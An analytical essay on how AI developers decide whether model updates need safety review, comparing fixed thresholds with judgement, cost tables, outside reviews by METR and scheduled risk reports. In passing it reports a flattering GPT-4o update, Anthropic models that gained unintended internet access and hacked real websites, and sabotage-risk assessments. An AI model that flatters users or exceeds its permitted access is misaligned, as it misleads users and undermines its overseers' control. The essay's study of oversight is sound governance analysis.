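The iRhythm and GPT-5.3-Codex cases both depended on how the maker interpreted a rule that bound it. iRhythm decided that its algorithm change was not significant, and OpenAI decided that a requirement had an unstated condition. The FDA could inspect iRhythm's records, reject its reasoning and require a new submission, but OpenAI's critics had only the published documents. The one public authority that might have settled the question about OpenAI would not say whether it was investigating.

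These cases became public because someone complained or investigated, so they do not show how often updates escape review. A missed review also does not necessarily mean that a dangerous product is on the market. Google's later tests of Deep Think found no critical level of risk, though users could not have known that during the week before Google published the results.

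## Fixed thresholds or case-by-case judgement

Several of the makers in these cases relied on their own reading of a word such as "significant" or "frontier". A fixed threshold, such as a date or an amount of training computation, would have left them less room for interpretation. But it would also have forced them to review harmless changes, and it could have missed a dangerous change just below it. Whoever writes a trigger has to choose between a threshold that outsiders can check and case-by-case judgement that can follow the actual risk.

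### When a review is worth its cost

A review is worth doing when p × H > C, where p is the chance that a change brings a serious new risk, H is the harm the review would avert, and C is the cost of the review and the delay. The break-even chance is C / H. H counts only harm that the review would prevent, so it was close to zero for OpenAI's review of the flattering GPT-4o update, which measured the wrong property.

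The table compares two invented companies. One sells software that turns recorded meetings into text, and the other sells a frontier model that might help criminals break into computers.

| | Meeting software | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an update brings a serious new risk | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Harm a review would avert | $20 million | $20 billion |
| Cost of review and delay | $200,000 | $5 million |
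| Expected harm averted per review | $20,000 | $100 million |
| Break-even chance | 1 in 100 | 1 in 4,000 |

The first company would waste money by reviewing everything. If it releases 50 updates a year, it would spend $10 million on reviews to avert an expected $1 million of harm. The frontier developer would save $5 million by skipping a single review, but at an expected cost of $100 million.

If the frontier developer skipped its reviews, it could easily come to believe, wrongly, that they were unnecessary, because 199 of every 200 skipped reviews would do no harm. At ten updates a year, it could skip every review for a decade and still have about a 61% chance of never releasing a dangerous update.

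Neither company needs precise numbers, because each is at least a factor of ten away from its break-even chance. But a developer may not know which of the two situations it is in. For example, the software-repair update looked routine until someone ran the network test.

### What a fixed line is good for

The main advantage of a fixed line is that outsiders can check whether a company has kept to it, as with the testing deadline that Anthropic missed in 2024. A fixed line also makes it harder to give in to pressure, because a developer usually decides whether to review an update when the update is finished, customers are waiting and a rival may be about to release something better. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that a company should honour a threshold even when it thinks a particular crossing "should not count", because people in a hurry to release a model will find excuses.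 He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise they would not dare to write strict ones, but he wants a much higher bar for loosening a rule just as a model is about to break it.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, prefers flexible rules but believes the older, stricter ones made Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons. That work needed people from many departments who had other priorities, and the published requirement gave them a shared goal.

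### How a strict line can distort the measurement

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development if a model was about to reach the next capability level before adequate safeguards were ready. A footnote allowed exceptions if competitors did not take similar precautions. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that the commitment to pause gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. Karnofsky felt that pressure himself, though he does not think it led the company to make unreasonable decisions.

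When a threshold has heavy consequences, a developer can come under pressure to argue that its model has not crossed it, because the developer has no choice about what to do once it has. Thresholds based on dates or amounts of computation leave little to argue about, but they are poor guides to danger. A threshold based on more direct signs of danger needs someone to interpret the evidence.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research requires judgement even though it contains a number. One way to meet it is for AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research and not because the company has more staff or computing power. In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had seen only the public version of its findings on Anthropic, concluded in *AI is dramatically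 accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had already crossed it. About two weeks later, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

Such disagreements may become more common. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

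OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a measure that leaves less to interpretation, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use the results to inform shared safety standards. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower figure is better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. He quotes a METR staff member who doubts that it is exactly right for pacing AI development but prefers it to computation alone because it also reflects gains in efficiency.

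OpenAI's proposal measures the perplexity of the base model, before fine-tuning and training in reasoning. As a trigger for reviewing updates, it therefore has the same gap as Anthropic's old measure of effective compute. The software-repair update would not have changed the base model's perplexity.

### What judgement depends on

Karnofsky argues that a rigid commitment helps only if the people who wrote it predicted the future well enough, and that otherwise it pushes staff to work on the wrong things. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show convincingly that its models posed little risk of helping people make chemical and biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, and when the evidence is this unclear, it is not obvious where to set a threshold.

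A developer that relies on judgement can skip pointless reviews and respond to dangers that nobody listed in advance, as OpenAI did when it paused access to its model for long tasks.

Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's new policy, mainly because dropping the promise to pause makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favourably because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain a promise it would not honour. If Anthropic had retained the promise and used its exception for competitors, it would have had a reason to play down how much its own models added to the risk. But they object that the company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

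Mowshowitz is much more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that they have contained the risk, and he expects each company to decide whether its own argument is strong. Readers who trust Anthropic to judge this may not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI. He also objects that no part of the policy acts as a gate before release, and thinks a company can always convince itself that a model is safe if the release matters enough.

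Events since then have supported both sides. Eadicicco reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the November pause on releases in an essay. The company had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier. A company that relies on judgement can evidently take a costly precaution, but it can also end that precaution whenever it likes.

However, case-by-case judgement can only address risks that somebody has noticed. In his August review, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records.

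### Who should decide

Even an honest developer has a weak incentive to review its own updates. Suppose a disaster would cost the frontier developer in the table $500 million in lawsuits and lost sales, and other people would bear the rest of the $20 billion loss. A review would save the company an expected $2.5 million but cost $5 million, so skipping it looks sensible to the company. For the company to break even on the review, the chance of disaster would have to be 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 4,000 when everyone's losses count.

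Device makers face the same temptation and also make the first decision about whether a change needs review, but an inspector can demand their written reasons and the FDA can overrule them. AI developers mostly decide alone. A government could take over the decision, but Mowshowitz acknowledges that an official with an arbitrary veto over releases could use it as leverage for other purposes. The government would also need enough expert staff to keep up with the updates. Most current proposals leave the first decision with the developer and try to make that decision easier to check.

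### Written reasons for not reviewing

AI developers could adopt something like the device makers' letter to file. For each update it does not fully review, the developer would record the baseline, the tests it ran and why the old review still holds. This would take very little work compared with a review.

Anthropic tried a version of this in 2025. It argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also argued that this conclusion would apply to future models within a specified scope. METR agreed with the risk assessment. Setting the scope in advance is better than giving a reason afterwards, because the company cannot tailor the scope to a finished model it wants to release.

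A written reason does little good until somebody else reads it. In iRhythm's case, that took almost three years. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside check that covers whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

An auditor could also read a random sample of the decisions not to review. Suppose a developer makes 100 such decisions a year and the auditor reads 10. If 20 of the 100 are unsound, the auditor has about a 90% chance of reading at least one of them. If only one is unsound, the chance is 10%. Sampling would probably expose a careless developer but miss a single serious error.

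### Outside reviewers

METR has tested outside review most thoroughly at Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of the company's February Risk Report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It expected Anthropic to amend the report.

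That review found errors, but METR published it in May, about three months after the model's release. Anthropic's policy now asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report. The company also says it will try to move towards having the full review finished before its board considers the report.

Reviewers' access has varied widely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers had much more access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what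 it had left out. Readers have to take some of those conclusions on trust, though METR has less reason than Anthropic to want a favourable answer.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all joined the pilot assessment in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but developers still largely control when outsiders are involved. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power in April 2026 to request a review but had not used it for the August report, as Mowshowitz notes. Google's framework provides for outside involvement "as needed", and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises it for not explaining when or how that would happen.

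These reviewers start from an assessment the developer has already written. If the developer decides an update needs no assessment, the reviewers have nothing to read unless the developer must record its reasons.

### Reviews on a schedule

A scheduled review does not depend on anyone noticing a change. Anthropic's three-month testing schedule led to rushed work, but its Risk Reports have been more successful so far. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the second report, says that Anthropic raised its risk rating in two of four areas, though neither went above "low". The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters for dangerous requests and answers. A review triggered by a new model could easily have missed this gap, because the fault was in the safeguards.

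Mowshowitz had doubted that scheduled reports would be useful. In August he concluded that he had been wrong, because Anthropic had revealed so much information it was not required to disclose, including the existence of an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

His earlier complaint that the reports come too slowly to keep up with releases still applies. The August report described Anthropic's models as of July 15, so its information was already a month old on publication. Scheduled reports can reveal slow changes and neglected safeguards, but a dangerous update may have been in use for months before the next report comes out.

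### Cheap tests that lead to full ones

Google's check for material changes in capability and its alert thresholds are both screening tests of this kind. In April 2026 Google added "tracked capability levels", which call for a proportionate assessment when a model could cause significant but not yet severe harm. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other a model's stealth and awareness of its situation. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* supports the addition but criticises the definition of the second level as vague, so deciding whether a model has reached that early-warning level still requires judgement.

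There is little public evidence on how many dangerous updates such tests miss, and the miss rate can determine whether they are worth using. Suppose a cheap test catches 90% of dangerous updates, wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and costs $2,000 per update for the meeting software and $50,000 for the frontier model. The table gives the expected cost of 1,000 updates, including the reviews and any harm they fail to prevent.

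| Policy | Meeting software | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| No reviews | $20 million | $100 billion |
| Full review of every update | $200 million | $5 billion |
| Cheap test, then full review if flagged | $14 million | $10.3 billion |

The cheap test is the best choice for the meeting software. For the frontier model, it is much better than nothing, but its expected cost is twice that of reviewing every update. About five of the 1,000 updates are dangerous, and the test misses a tenth of them, at an expected cost of $10 billion. It would have to catch more than about 95% of dangerous updates to beat full reviews.

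The frontier developer could estimate the test's miss rate by running it on versions that full reviews have found dangerous, including some fine-tuned for the purpose. It could also make the test more sensitive and accept more false alarms. If the test caught 99% of dangerous updates and wrongly flagged 30% of safe ones, the total cost would fall to about $2.6 billion, roughly half the cost of reviewing every update.
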